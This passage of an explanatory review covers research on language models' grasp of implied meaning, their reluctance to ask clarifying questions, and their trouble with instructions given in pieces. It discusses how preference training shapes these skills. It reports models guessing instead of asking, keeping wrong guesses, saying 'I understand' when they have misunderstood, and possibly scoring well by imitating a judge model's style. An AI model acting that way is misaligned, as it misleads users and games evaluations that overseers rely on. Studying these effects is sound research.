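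It's even harder to tell what caused GPT-4's higher score, because Ruis and colleagues didn't know the model's size or how OpenAI had trained it. Its advantage was also mostly on the items that needed the least context. When the researchers sorted some of the exchanges by type, GPT-4 did much better than Cohere's tuned model on exchanges where the answer means the same thing in almost any setting, such as "You know all these people?" answered with "Some", which means "not all". The two models did about equally well on exchanges such as "Want to stay for a nightcap?" answered with "I've gotta get up early", where the person asking has to know why an early start is a reason not to stay up drinking.

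Written reasoning helped with some of the hard cases. In one, someone asks, "Is there a bus I can get to the station?" and is told, "You can't rely on it." The reply implies that there is a bus, but models persistently took it to mean no. With five plain examples, GPT-4 misread the reply in all six wordings of the prompt. When it reasoned first, GPT-4 got five of the six right, noting in one of them that the bus might exist but be unreliable.

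A model that picks the right interpretation on a test may still fail to act on it in conversation. Text-davinci-002 chose correctly almost 80% of the time when it had five examples, yet it also told a user "Yes, I have seen your phone." One reply is weak evidence, but it illustrates why a yes-or-no test can't establish that a chatbot will respond helpfully to what someone means, or ask when it isn't sure.

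### Explaining why a speaker chose those words

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, wanted a richer task and models whose training was public. Their dataset, ALTPRAG, gives a model a short situation, an opening remark and two possible replies that mean roughly the same thing. In one item, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday and one asks, "Are you going to the gym?" The other could answer yes with "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" or with "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain what the speaker intends by one of the replies and when someone might prefer it to the other.

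GPT-4o wrote the replies and a reference explanation for each. Three of the researchers, all with some training in pragmatics (the study of how context shapes meaning), checked every item and kept the 650 of 1,298 that all three approved. Asking separately about the two replies in each item doubled the total to 1,300, although both halves use the same conversations.

The main comparison covered six models at three stages of training: base, after SFT and after DPO. The Allen Institute for AI did the later training for all six, two of which are relatives of the Tülu 3 model described earlier. Yu and colleagues used the same assistant-style prompt at every stage. Lin and colleagues had designed this prompt to get useful answers from base models, so it gave the base models some of the help they needed for a fair comparison.

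GPT-4.1 then graded each explanation from 1 to 10 against the reference. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6. After DPO, models generally scored 8 or more. GPT-4.1 also compared explanations in pairs, choosing the one that better captured the intention in the reference. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, one of the institute's models, GPT-4.1 chose the SFT version's explanation over the base model's 73.1% of the time, and the DPO version's over the SFT version's 80.2% of the time.

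SFT, however, seems to have made the explanations of the largest OLMo-2 model (32 billion parameters) slightly worse, since GPT-4.1 preferred the base model's 56.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 preferred the DPO version's explanations to the SFT version's 92.3% of the time, and to the base model's 85.8% of the time. Part of DPO's gain over SFT may therefore have come from undoing damage done by SFT, but its gain over the base model is still much larger than any in the comparison of OpenAI's models.

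Base models also improved between the two studies. When Yu and colleagues gave newer ones the yes-or-no test without examples, the three OLMo-2 base models scored 71.7%, 70.5% and 75.5%. GPT-3 had scored 57.7%, though it is several times larger than any of them. The newer base models did about as well as OpenAI's fine-tuned models had done under the same conditions. The exchanges have been public since 2020, so some may have appeared in the newer models' pretraining text. But pretraining also made a difference on ALTPRAG, whose items were new. A Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters, pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 6.48 there, compared with 6.13 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model, which was pretrained on 4 trillion.

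These results weaken the original conclusion that pretraining alone doesn't produce this ability. Better pretraining was enough without fine-tuning, at least for choosing between yes and no.

### The problem with a model as judge

DPO's large gains on ALTPRAG depend on GPT-4.1's judgments of written explanations. GPT-4.1 compared the explanations with references written by GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. GPT-4o had also written some of the replies in the Tülu 3 data used for SFT, so learning to write like GPT-4o could raise a tuned model's score even if the model understood the speaker no better.

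The DPO stage used preference pairs from the Tülu 3 project. Yu and colleagues don't identify who or what chose the better reply in each pair. If a GPT model chose, DPO would have trained the models to write replies that GPT models rate highly, and the judge is also a GPT model. If people chose, the concern would be broader: training rewards whatever readers find impressive, including length and polish.

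One published example shows how this could work. A nervous man says before his first parachute jump, "I packed the parachute myself, but I'm sure it won't open." His instructor replies, "Don't worry, we've double-checked it. You're in safe hands." The SFT version of a Llama model explained that the instructor wanted to reassure the man and make him feel secure. The DPO version gave the same explanation at greater length, added that the reply conveyed professionalism, and discussed the alternative reply, a joke about the man's possible death. GPT-4.1 preferred the DPO version because it covered both reassurance and professionalism, as the reference did. Both versions interpreted the instructor's reply correctly, but the DPO version's answer was more complete.

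In another example, the improvement was partly in understanding. A house painter asks his brother to move a ladder, and one possible reply is "Didn't realize it was in your way. I'll move it now." The OLMo-2 7B base model produced the wrong claim that this reply didn't necessarily offer to move the ladder. The SFT version's output avoided the mistake by not discussing that reply. The DPO version's output correctly described a speaker who acknowledges an oversight and then offers to fix it.

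As precautions, Yu and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to judge content and ignore format, and they left incoherent answers out of the averages, which if anything helped the base models. They also had two trained annotators rate a sample of the answers. Within each stage of training, the annotators and GPT-4.1 ranked the explanations similarly, with a correlation of about 0.85 for base and SFT models and 0.65 for DPO models, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

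Those correlations can't rule out a bias towards DPO, because a judge could rank the DPO explanations sensibly among themselves while giving them all an extra point. The annotators' choices between 50 pairs of SFT and DPO explanations are a better test of this. Their agreement with GPT-4.1 was 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, so the preference for DPO explanations is probably not just a quirk of GPT-4.1. But people can also be swayed by a fuller or better-organised answer, so while the check supports the claim that DPO produced better explanations, it doesn't show how much the models' interpretations improved.

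A yes-or-no test of the same models would have helped, because a model's prose style can't affect its score. Yu and colleagues report such scores only for base models. If the DPO versions had also scored well above the SFT versions on such a test, it would be much harder to attribute the ALTPRAG gains to writing style.

### Training aimed at implied meaning

In the studies described so far, developers were training general assistants, and any improvement in handling implicatures was a side effect. Other researchers have tried to train the skill directly. Shengguang Wu and colleagues argued in 2024 that preference tuning can improve a model's pragmatic ability with almost no loss in its other abilities. They used a form of DPO applied only to certain layers of the network. The most successful version was trained on questions about social situations, with answers from people.

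The method did less well in a later comparison. *PragReST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Qwen3-8B, a chatbot that had already been fine-tuned. Accuracy fell from 73.4% to 67.5% on PragMega, a test covering several kinds of implied meaning, and barely changed on the test from Ruis and colleagues, from 80.3% to 80.0%. Park and colleagues had to adapt the method for a model that reasons before answering, so this wasn't an exact repetition. But the results suggest that preference data about social situations don't reliably improve the interpretation of implied meaning.

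Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, based their reward on Reddit votes, which seem a promising source because a joke that suits one discussion may fail in another. They trained a reward model on about 400,000 comments to predict, from a comment and the surrounding discussion, whether the comment would do well in users' votes. A comment counted as successful if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. The reward model was right about 71% of the time.

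Scott and Roberts then used it to train six base models by reinforcement learning without SFT first, which makes the effect of the reward easier to isolate. The benefits were small. When training used ordinary chat prompts, Falcon-1B's score on a humour test rose from 0.498 to 0.514, and LLaMA-8B's from 0.509 to 0.512. If the test had equal numbers of jokes and non-jokes, guessing would score about 0.5. Falcon-1B improved at recognising sentiment, from 0.584 to 0.620, while LLaMA-8B got slightly worse. Truthfulness scores fell in all six models. Neither humour nor sentiment directly tests implicature, so these results give only weak support to the idea that popular approval teaches a model to understand context.

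A second version of the reward model also received each comment's Reddit community and posting time as inputs. It predicted votes better, but Falcon-1B's humour score fell to 0.491 after training with it, below the base model's. Scott and Roberts suspect that the reward model was using the community and the time as shortcuts. InstructGPT's reward model could have used the length of a reply in the same way.

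Park and colleagues rewarded correct interpretations instead of approval. They had a chatbot invent situations with an implied meaning, write a question and answer about each one, and discard the half in which its confidence was lowest. They then prompted it to compare what a speaker had said with what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else. If Juan had intended to come to the party, for example, he would probably have said yes, so his mention of work suggests a refusal. The researchers used the successful reasoning for supervised fine-tuning, but removed the prompt that asked for the comparison so that the model would learn to make it unprompted.

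In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model wrote several answers to each question, and the starting chatbot judged whether they matched the reference answer. Its verdicts matched people's on 80 of 100 examples that the researchers checked. But three of the final tests had fixed answers, so a model couldn't do well on them merely by writing answers that a judge would accept. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs of Qwen3-14B. MetoQA tests whether a model can tell what an indirect expression refers to, such as "the White House" for the people who work there.

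| Test | Starting chatbot | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PragMega | 81.7% | 84.6% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| Yes-or-no test | 82.7% | 84.2% | 85.1% | 86.2% |
| MetoQA | 71.8% | 80.1% | 79.8% | 80.0% |

Of these studies, this one measures the effect of a reward stage most cleanly, because each run has a saved model from just before that stage. SFT accounts for most of the improvement. Reinforcement learning added 1.4 points on PragMega, 0.9 on the yes-or-no test, and nothing on MetoQA. The gain on the yes-or-no test is smaller than the variation between training runs. But the starting chatbot had already been through its developer's fine-tuning, so these figures measure what an extra round of rewards adds to a capable model. A first round might add more.

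Park and colleagues also used ALTPRAG, with GPT-4.1 as judge. Leaving out ties, GPT-4.1 rated the final model's explanations above the SFT version's only 53.9% of the time. DPO had won by far wider margins in most of Yu and colleagues' comparisons. The margin may be smaller here because rewards for correct interpretation improve a model's general writing quality less than preference training does, or because the Qwen3 chatbot already wrote well.

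Small recent models score close to the human average on the yes-or-no test. Gemma-4-E4B, a 2026 model from Google, scored 82.3% before the extra training and 84.0% after it. The first score is about what GPT-4 achieved without examples. Since people average only 86.2%, partly because some exchanges are ambiguous, the test is no longer much use for comparing strong models.

Park and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini sort the Qwen3 models' errors on PragMega, and its labels agreed with people's about 83% of the time. After the full training, the models were better at finding what a speaker left unsaid. Errors from taking a remark too literally fell from 30 to 15, and errors from missing the speaker's purpose fell from 40 to 22. However, errors from reading in a meaning that the context didn't support did not fall.

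## Clarifying questions: how preference training discourages them

A listener who isn't sure what a speaker means can ask, but tests of implied meaning leave out this option. If a user working on a screenplay types "Have you seen my phone?", a chatbot can ask whether the sentence is a line of dialogue or a real question. Chatbots seldom do this, and preference training may be part of the reason.

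### Conversation as joint work

Herbert Clark, who observed that people tailor their words to their listeners, also studied how they make sure they have been understood. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) starts from common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people in a conversation share and take each other to share. Common ground changes as the conversation proceeds, as *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) had already stressed. Clark calls the process of keeping it up to date grounding. This is different from referential grounding, which connects words to the world.

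Clark and Brennan argue that a speaker needs the listener's help even to ask a question. In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara replies "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and then she answers no. Alan uttered his question at the start, but he didn't succeed in asking it until Barbara had checked what he said. They both needed to believe that she had understood him well enough for their purposes. The standard is higher for some purposes. For example, someone taking down a book's identification number will often repeat it back.

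Evidence of understanding can be a brief "uh huh", steady attention or a suitable next remark. People in a conversation also try to keep their combined effort low. A clarifying question adds a turn, so it is worth asking only if it is likely to save more work than it causes.

### Comparing a model's next message with a person's

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić et al., 2023) measures how often language models produce three grounding acts. A clarification checks what the other person meant, as in "Do you mean your manager?" A follow-up question asks for more about something already understood. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", signals understanding. The researchers counted acknowledgements only when the message did nothing else.

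They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English or tried to persuade someone to donate to charity. For every message from the expert (the supporter, teacher or persuader), they gave a model the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the acts in both the model's message and the expert's original.

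GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. In the emotional support conversations, people asked follow-up questions in 27.9% of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 10.8%. People asked for clarification in 3.1%, and GPT-3.5 never did. In one conversation, someone leaving for a new job was sad because their friends at work were upset about it. The human supporter asked whether the person was happy about the new job, while GPT-3.5 offered sympathy and advice about communication. The gap varied a good deal. In the English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 11.6% of its messages and the teachers in 12.0% of theirs.

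Frequency can mislead, because a model could ask the right number of questions in the wrong places. Shaikh and colleagues therefore also measured agreement with people, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a supporter asks follow-up questions in 28% of messages, and a model asks them equally often but at random. They will agree on about 60% of messages, mostly because neither asks one. Since κ measures agreement beyond chance, it is 0 in this case, and it would be 1 if they agreed perfectly. GPT-3.5's κ with people averaged 0.11 for follow-up questions and almost exactly 0 for clarifications.

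People don't always agree about when to ask, either. Shaikh and colleagues had pairs of therapists and counsellors independently write the next message at 50 points in the support conversations. Their agreement was 0.36 for follow-up questions, 0.29 for acknowledgements and 0.48 for clarifications, although the last figure is based on only four clarifications. A model with a low score therefore differs from a human supporter more than another supporter would, but its individual replies aren't necessarily bad.

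GPT-3.5 asked more follow-up questions when a prompt encouraged all three acts but warned against overusing them. It asked them in 42.3% of its messages, 1.5 times as often as people did. Its agreement with people on follow-up questions rose from 0.12 to 0.26, but agreement on clarifications stayed around zero.

The three acts also leave out one of Clark and Brennan's main kinds of evidence of understanding, a suitable next remark. By that standard, a chatbot that correctly answers a clear question has done its share of the grounding without any of these acts. But if it guesses wrong about what the user meant, the user may have to read a long answer to discover the mistake and write another message to correct it.

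This seems to happen often in real use. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied logs from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Corrections and rewordings of requests made up about 23% of users' messages, compared with 7% in a dataset where a person played the assistant, though the human assistants had different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. The human assistants asked for clarification in only 2% of their messages, the same rate as the chatbots, so a low rate is evidently a problem only if the assistant fails to ask when it lacks something it needs.

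Newer models still rarely ask in such cases. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, examined 5,000 queries to a commercial assistant and judged that more than half lacked important information, such as the budget in a request for a laptop recommendation. Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked for clarification on fewer than 11% of the incomplete queries.

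### What changed during training

Testing only a finished chatbot can't show which stage of training made it less likely to ask questions, so Shaikh and colleagues followed one open model, Mistral 7B, through two stages. They fine-tuned it on example conversations and saved ten copies along the way. Then they took the copy that agreed best with people, trained it further with DPO, and saved ten more. Each copy wrote the supporter's messages in the emotional support conversations.

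Agreement with people showed no trend across the SFT copies but fell across the DPO copies as training went on. The correlation between the amount of DPO training and kappa was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifications, where −1 would mean the points fell exactly on a downward line.

This is good evidence that preference training caused the decline, because each copy differed from the last only in having had more preference training. But it comes from a single run, and a correlation measures how consistent a decline is, not how large. Some drop was also likely because training started from the best SFT copy, whose high score was probably partly luck. But luck would explain an initial drop better than a continuing decline.

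The researchers found a similar pattern in the Archangel models, which another group had released for comparing training methods. These were versions of Llama 7B trained on human preferences with either DPO or proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT. Relative to the SFT version, agreement with people fell by an average of 42.5% after DPO and 39.0% after PPO. The acts also became less frequent, by an average of 12.1% after DPO and 7.0% after PPO.

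Some increases don't show up in these averages. The table gives the share of messages in the support conversations that contain each act, with kappa in brackets. For people, kappa is the agreement between counsellors.

| Writer | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9% (0.36) | 12.9% (0.30) | 3.1% (0.48) |
| Mistral after SFT | 20.0% (0.18) | 12.1% (0.27) | 0.5% (0.12) |
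| Mistral after DPO | 16.0% (0.15) | 19.1% (0.19) | 0.9% (0.10) |
| Llama after SFT | 15.2% (0.19) | 16.7% (0.29) | 2.2% (0.14) |
| Llama after DPO | 11.2% (0.12) | 16.1% (0.18) | 2.1% (0.05) |
| Llama after PPO | 12.1% (0.13) | 14.1% (0.20) | 2.6% (0.07) |

After DPO, Mistral produced acknowledgements more often than it had before, and more often than people did. Its clarifications doubled, but both rates represent about ten messages or fewer, so the change could easily be chance. The share of its messages with one of the three acts rose from 32.6% to 36.0%. PPO also made clarifications slightly more frequent in the Llama model. They rose by 15% while the other two acts fell by 20% and 16%, which gives an average fall of 7.0% across the three.

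The claim that preference training erodes grounding is too broad if it means that models perform fewer grounding acts of every kind. In all three comparisons, follow-up questions became rarer and the models' use of all three acts matched people's choices less well. Mistral's drops in agreement are each within the margin of error, but the trend across its copies makes them more credible. The extra acknowledgements are hardly reassuring, since a model that says "I understand" when it has misunderstood can give the user false confidence.

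The evidence that preference training makes clarifying questions in particular less frequent is weak. Before any fine-tuning, the Llama model asked for clarification in 3.0% of messages, almost exactly the human rate. SFT lowered that to 2.2%, and neither reward method changed it much. Preference training may worsen the timing of clarifying questions more than it reduces their number, or it may keep a model that already seldom asks them from learning to do so.

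### Why raters prefer an answer

The training data help to explain why questions became rarer. Mistral's preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset in which a language model judged the replies. Shaikh and colleagues found a question in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones, so training on these pairs would have favoured replies without questions. But they counted any question, including a closing "Does that help?", so the figures don't show how the judge treated useful clarifying questions.

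Human raters can have a similar preference. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) identified features on which paired replies differed in seven preference datasets and estimated how well each feature predicted which reply raters chose. In HH-RLHF, one of the datasets behind the Archangel models, a reply that gave direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question was 7 percentage points more likely to be chosen, after adjusting for length. A reply that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question was 14 points less likely to be chosen. But preferences differed widely between datasets, and a correlation can't establish that raters disliked the clarifying question itself.

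Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that preference training discourages clarifying questions because raters judge replies before seeing how the conversation continues. A direct answer looks complete to them even if it rests on a guess, while a question helps only after the user has replied. InstructGPT's contractors also skipped very unclear prompts, which would have included some where a question was the best reply.

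A toy example shows what such a rater misses. Suppose a request has two meanings, and the model's best guess is right with probability p. If it asks first, it will give the right answer with probability q, but the extra turn has a cost c. Asking is better when

q − c > p

If a request has two equally likely meanings, the chance p that a guess is right is 0.5. If the chance q of a right answer after asking is 0.9, and the inconvenience c of asking is 0.1, then asking is worth q − c = 0.8 and guessing only 0.5. If one meaning is 95% likely, guessing is worth 0.95, so the model should answer without asking. A rater who sees only the next reply can estimate p, but has to imagine the rest of the exchange to estimate q. Early guesses can be harmful, especially as models do worse when users give their instructions in pieces.

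### Judging a reply by what happens next

If the problem is when responses are judged, reward training should be able to encourage good questions once the reward takes the rest of the conversation into account. Zhang, Knox and Choi tested this with factual questions for which several people had given answers. For each distinct answer, they simulated a user who had that answer in mind. When the model asked a clarifying question, each simulated user replied, and the model then answered. The question scored well if it led to the right answers for many of the users. If asking and answering directly tied, the direct answer won.

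Zhang, Knox and Choi took models that SFT had taught to ask clarifying questions and trained them with DPO on pairs of candidate questions. The paper's most informative comparison is between two versions that differ almost only in how the questions were ranked. One used rankings from an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million judgments of single replies, and the other used rankings based on the answers that followed the questions. The scores below measure how well the final answers matched those the users wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100.

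| Model | After SFT | DPO, judging the question alone | DPO, judging the later answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The algorithm, the starting models and the candidate questions were the same, so the difference must come from what the reward measured. This is strong evidence against blaming reward training itself. In a separate test, models could choose between asking and answering. DPO with the later outcome as its reward increased how often Llama 2 asked a question, from 12% of queries to 56%.

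These gains may not carry over to real conversations because the users were simulated. In the final test, GPT-4 played the users and knew the answer each one wanted. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply could still have given a useful hint. Even on questions with a single correct answer, Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 when it answered directly to 38.3 when it asked first, so clearing up ambiguity can't fully explain that gain.

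Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer tasks: writing documents, programming and solving mathematics problems. For each possible reply, they simulated how the conversation might continue for a few turns, with GPT-4o-mini playing a user who had a particular goal. The reward was the average, over those continuations, of

success at the task − a penalty for length + a score for interactivity

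Another language model scored interactivity. The penalty counted the words the user had to read and write, so asking a question could lower the penalty if it prevented a long, mistaken answer.

The choice of reward can change which reply scores higher. In one example, a user wanted a function to split a text file into words. One reply supplied code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't asked for. Another first asked about the user's preferences. A language model judging helpfulness gave the code the higher score because it looked more complete. A reward for immediate success gave both replies zero, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. A reward that accounted for later turns in the conversation gave the question a much higher score.

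Training on this reward improved results on all three tasks in simulation. On mathematics, the starting model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, got 11.0% of answers right, and 12.5% with a prompt that encouraged questions. SFT on conversations chosen by the new reward raised this to 13.5%, and DPO raised it to 16.5%. The test had only 200 problems, so the last increase could be partly chance. Some gains also appeared with real users, at least for writing. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, those using CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those using the starting model and took 10.4% less time.

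### Learning when to ask

A model can score well on incomplete requests by asking for clarification every time. To check for this, Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM on ambiguous and clear questions about a passage, a task unlike those it was trained on. CollabLLM asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the starting model, and on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. The gap between the two rates widened from about 7 percentage points to 25, so the model had become better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, though it also asked more needless questions.

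Zhang, Knox and Choi's Llama 2 model was only slightly better than chance at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. Its decisions about when to ask for clarification matched people's judgments of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. It was better at recognising when it could safely answer a clear question, at 61.9% against 55.4%. A separate classifier matched people's judgments of ambiguity more often, at 59.0%, but using it to decide when to ask led to slightly worse final answers. Asking about an ambiguity doesn't help if the model can't use the reply. A model may also detect internally that information is missing and still answer immediately.

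Later methods more directly reward the decision to ask. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), the model loses 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for a question that misses everything it needs. It gains 0.8 for a question about at least one missing item and 1 for a question that covers them all. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) also rewards each question for drawing out the missing fact, and adds a bonus at the end to control when the model asks.

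Zhang, Bao and colleagues combined immediate and delayed rewards. They took complete requests, such as a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications, and removed details until only "Help me work on this article" remained. Because they knew what they had removed, they could count how many missing details each question recovered. Each question earned a reward for the details it recovered immediately, plus the average quality of the final answers it could lead to, minus a penalty for every turn. A question that recovered nothing scored below the average for that point in the conversation.

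The resulting model, based on Qwen3.5-27B, obtained missing information for more than 88% of the vague requests without asking too often about complete ones. Real requests may be harder to tell apart, since the vaguest ones in this test were typically only five to ten tokens long, and length alone was a strong clue that they were vague. Another model, GLM-5.1, wrote the candidate questions used in training and could see the missing details while writing them. Training then made the Qwen-based model more likely to produce the better candidates. The method is therefore partly imitation, and its success can't be credited to the reward alone.

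Rewards for whole conversations don't guarantee better timing, either. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested models on dialogues where they had to work out what an ambiguous expression meant. ArCHer, a reinforcement learning method for multi-turn conversations, earned about as much reward overall as SFT. But on dialogues where an ideal questioner would need three questions, it answered after the right number only 34.2% of the time, compared with 66.7% for SFT. Another method reached 83.3% on those dialogues but did slightly worse than SFT on dialogues that needed two questions.

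Tests that deduct points for each question can also rank models differently from tests of accuracy. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), Llama 4 Scout often found out what the user wanted but scored poorly because of the deductions for its questions and the penalties they incurred. GPT-4.1 did well with few questions and few penalties. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, one method that asked questions identified the right referent 78.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a system that never asked.

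A question adds to common ground only if the model uses the reply. In the CollabLLM study, one participant complained that the assistant had asked for information the participant had already given.

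## Instructions given in pieces: why models lose track

People often tell a chatbot what they want a bit at a time, adding details they left out after reading each reply. The chatbot then has to combine the new details with the earlier ones and drop any part of its previous answer that no longer fits. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) found that models perform much worse this way than when they get the same information in a single message.

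### Splitting an instruction

The researchers took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces. One was a maths problem about how long it will take Jay to have 60 snowballs if Jay can build 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first piece is only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other pieces give the opponent (Jay's sister), the building rate, the target of 60 and the melting rate.

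Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour but eight melt, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours to reach 60. A model that has been told everything except the melting rate will answer three hours. If it answers after the first message, which gives no numbers, it has to make them all up.

GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had all the pieces, chose which to reveal next, at most one per message, and worded each to fit the conversation. The model under test wasn't told that more details were coming. At each turn, it could answer, ask a question or discuss the problem. The conversation ended when it answered correctly or the pieces ran out, so it could make several attempts rather than the one it had when it received the whole instruction at once.

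To check whether rewording alone made the instructions harder, Laban and colleagues also gave the models all the pieces together, as a bulleted list in one message. Scores averaged 95.1% of those for the original instructions, so the pieces preserved nearly everything the models needed.

The study covered 15 chatbots, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six tasks: writing Python functions, database queries, commands for software tools, answers to arithmetic problems, table captions and summaries. Giving the instructions in pieces lowered scores by an average of 39%, and every model did worse on every task. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 96.6% to 72.6% on Python functions and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. Thinking at length before replying did not visibly protect the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, from the drop.

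In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two pieces caused the problem. But the same two models did no worse at translating a document when it arrived two sentences at a time. They could translate each new pair and leave the rest alone. The problem seems to arise when a new message changes what the whole answer should be.

### Best-case ability and reliability

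Because each model attempted each instruction ten times, the researchers could separate what it achieved in its better runs from how much its runs varied:

best-case ability = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Splitting the instructions lowered best-case ability by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. A model's good and bad runs on the same split instruction differed by about 50 points on average.

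These measures are crude for the four tasks that a model either passes or fails, so they don't establish that the models' ability was nearly intact. Suppose a model solves a problem in nine runs out of ten with the whole instruction, and in two out of ten with the pieces. Its 90th percentile score is 100 both times, so the whole decline counts as unreliability. The result means that models could often still solve a problem in some conversations. Someone who equates understanding with reliable ability would still consider the drop in reliability a serious loss of understanding.

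Reducing the randomness in the models' output hardly helped, since one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. With the randomness setting at zero for both the chatbot and the simulated user, unreliability stayed at around 30 points.

### How an early guess spoils an answer

Laban and colleagues describe a conversation in which Llama 3.1 8B had to calculate total calories from a problem given in six pieces. The correct answer was 85,000. The model's first reply described four pastries that had nothing to do with the problem. It interpreted the user's later details correctly but kept updating figures based on its own assumptions. Its final answer covered only the mini blueberry muffins, which were half of the calculation.

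The same pattern appeared more widely in the coding and maths tasks. Models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Part of this difference may arise because conversations stop at the first correct answer, so successful ones tend to be shorter and a first attempt tends to fall relatively late in them. But other evidence also suggests that models keep parts of their early guesses. Even correct programs were 27% longer on average when written over several turns than when written from the whole instruction.

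### Weak tracking or mistaken assumptions

One explanation is that models are bad at keeping track of a conversation. The summarising task gives this some support. After eight messages, each with new documents, 20% of the citations in the models' summaries were to documents from the last message, compared with 8% for the second and third.

Forgetting explains only part of the problem, since repeating the details doesn't fully solve it. When Laban and colleagues added a final message that restated everything the user had said, GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it had scored 90.9% when the list of pieces was the only message. Since the final message contained essentially the same information in both cases, the remaining gap of about 14 points must come mostly from the conversation before it, most likely from the model's own replies.

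*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that guessing early is a sensible policy for a model whose training rewards helpfulness and penalises evasive replies. When a request is incomplete, the model assumes what a typical user would want and gives a provisional answer. The simulated user then supplies the next detail without ever saying that the guess is wrong, so the model treats the guess as accepted.

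People also tend to carry on when they hear no objection. But real users often do object in the Bing Chat and WildChat logs, so the test may be harder than ordinary use in this respect. It is also easier in one way, because the simulated user always eventually gives all the necessary information.

Liu and colleagues tested their account by putting a second language model between the user and the chatbot. It rewrote the conversation so far as one complete request, which the chatbot answered instead. Another model derived general rules for the rewriting by comparing failed conversations with successful single messages for the same tasks. One rule was to collect the details the user had given and ignore the assistant's replies and speculative examples. The table shows average scores on four of the original tasks.

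| Model | Whole instruction | In pieces | In pieces, then rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

Rewriting restored 55% to 62% of the performance each model had lost. A memory system that retrieved facts from the conversation helped much less, raising GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.6% to 56.5%. So the chatbots could do many of the tasks they had failed, once somebody had worked out what the task was.

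The result also counts against part of the paper's own theory. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models can't solve the problem, because users leave out information and no model can recover what isn't there. That is true after the first message, but by the last one the user has supplied every piece, and the rewriting model found much of what was needed in the same transcript. The rule about ignoring the assistant's replies removes the chatbot's old guesses, which doesn't depend on a particular user's habits either.

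Guessing is a good policy only if the model drops the guess when the facts change. Helpfulness training plausibly explains why models guess early, but it explains less well why they keep the guess after the user has contradicted it.

Training can reduce the problem too. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to wait until it has all the details, then answer as it would have answered the complete instruction. Llama 3.1 8B's score on split instructions rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. The only guidance on answers came from the model's own responses to single-message instructions, so it probably already had much of the ability it needed for the higher score.

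### Rewarding a model for holding back

Laban and colleagues tested only finished chatbots. In *ICPO*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after a reward stage. They trained two Qwen2.5 chatbots, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, by RLVR on maths problems. A correct answer received a reward of 1 and anything else received 0.

After this training, the models answered incomplete questions directly more often and were less likely to ask for the missing information or express uncertainty. This is unsurprising, because a reply that asked for more information always scored 0, while a guess had some chance of scoring 1.

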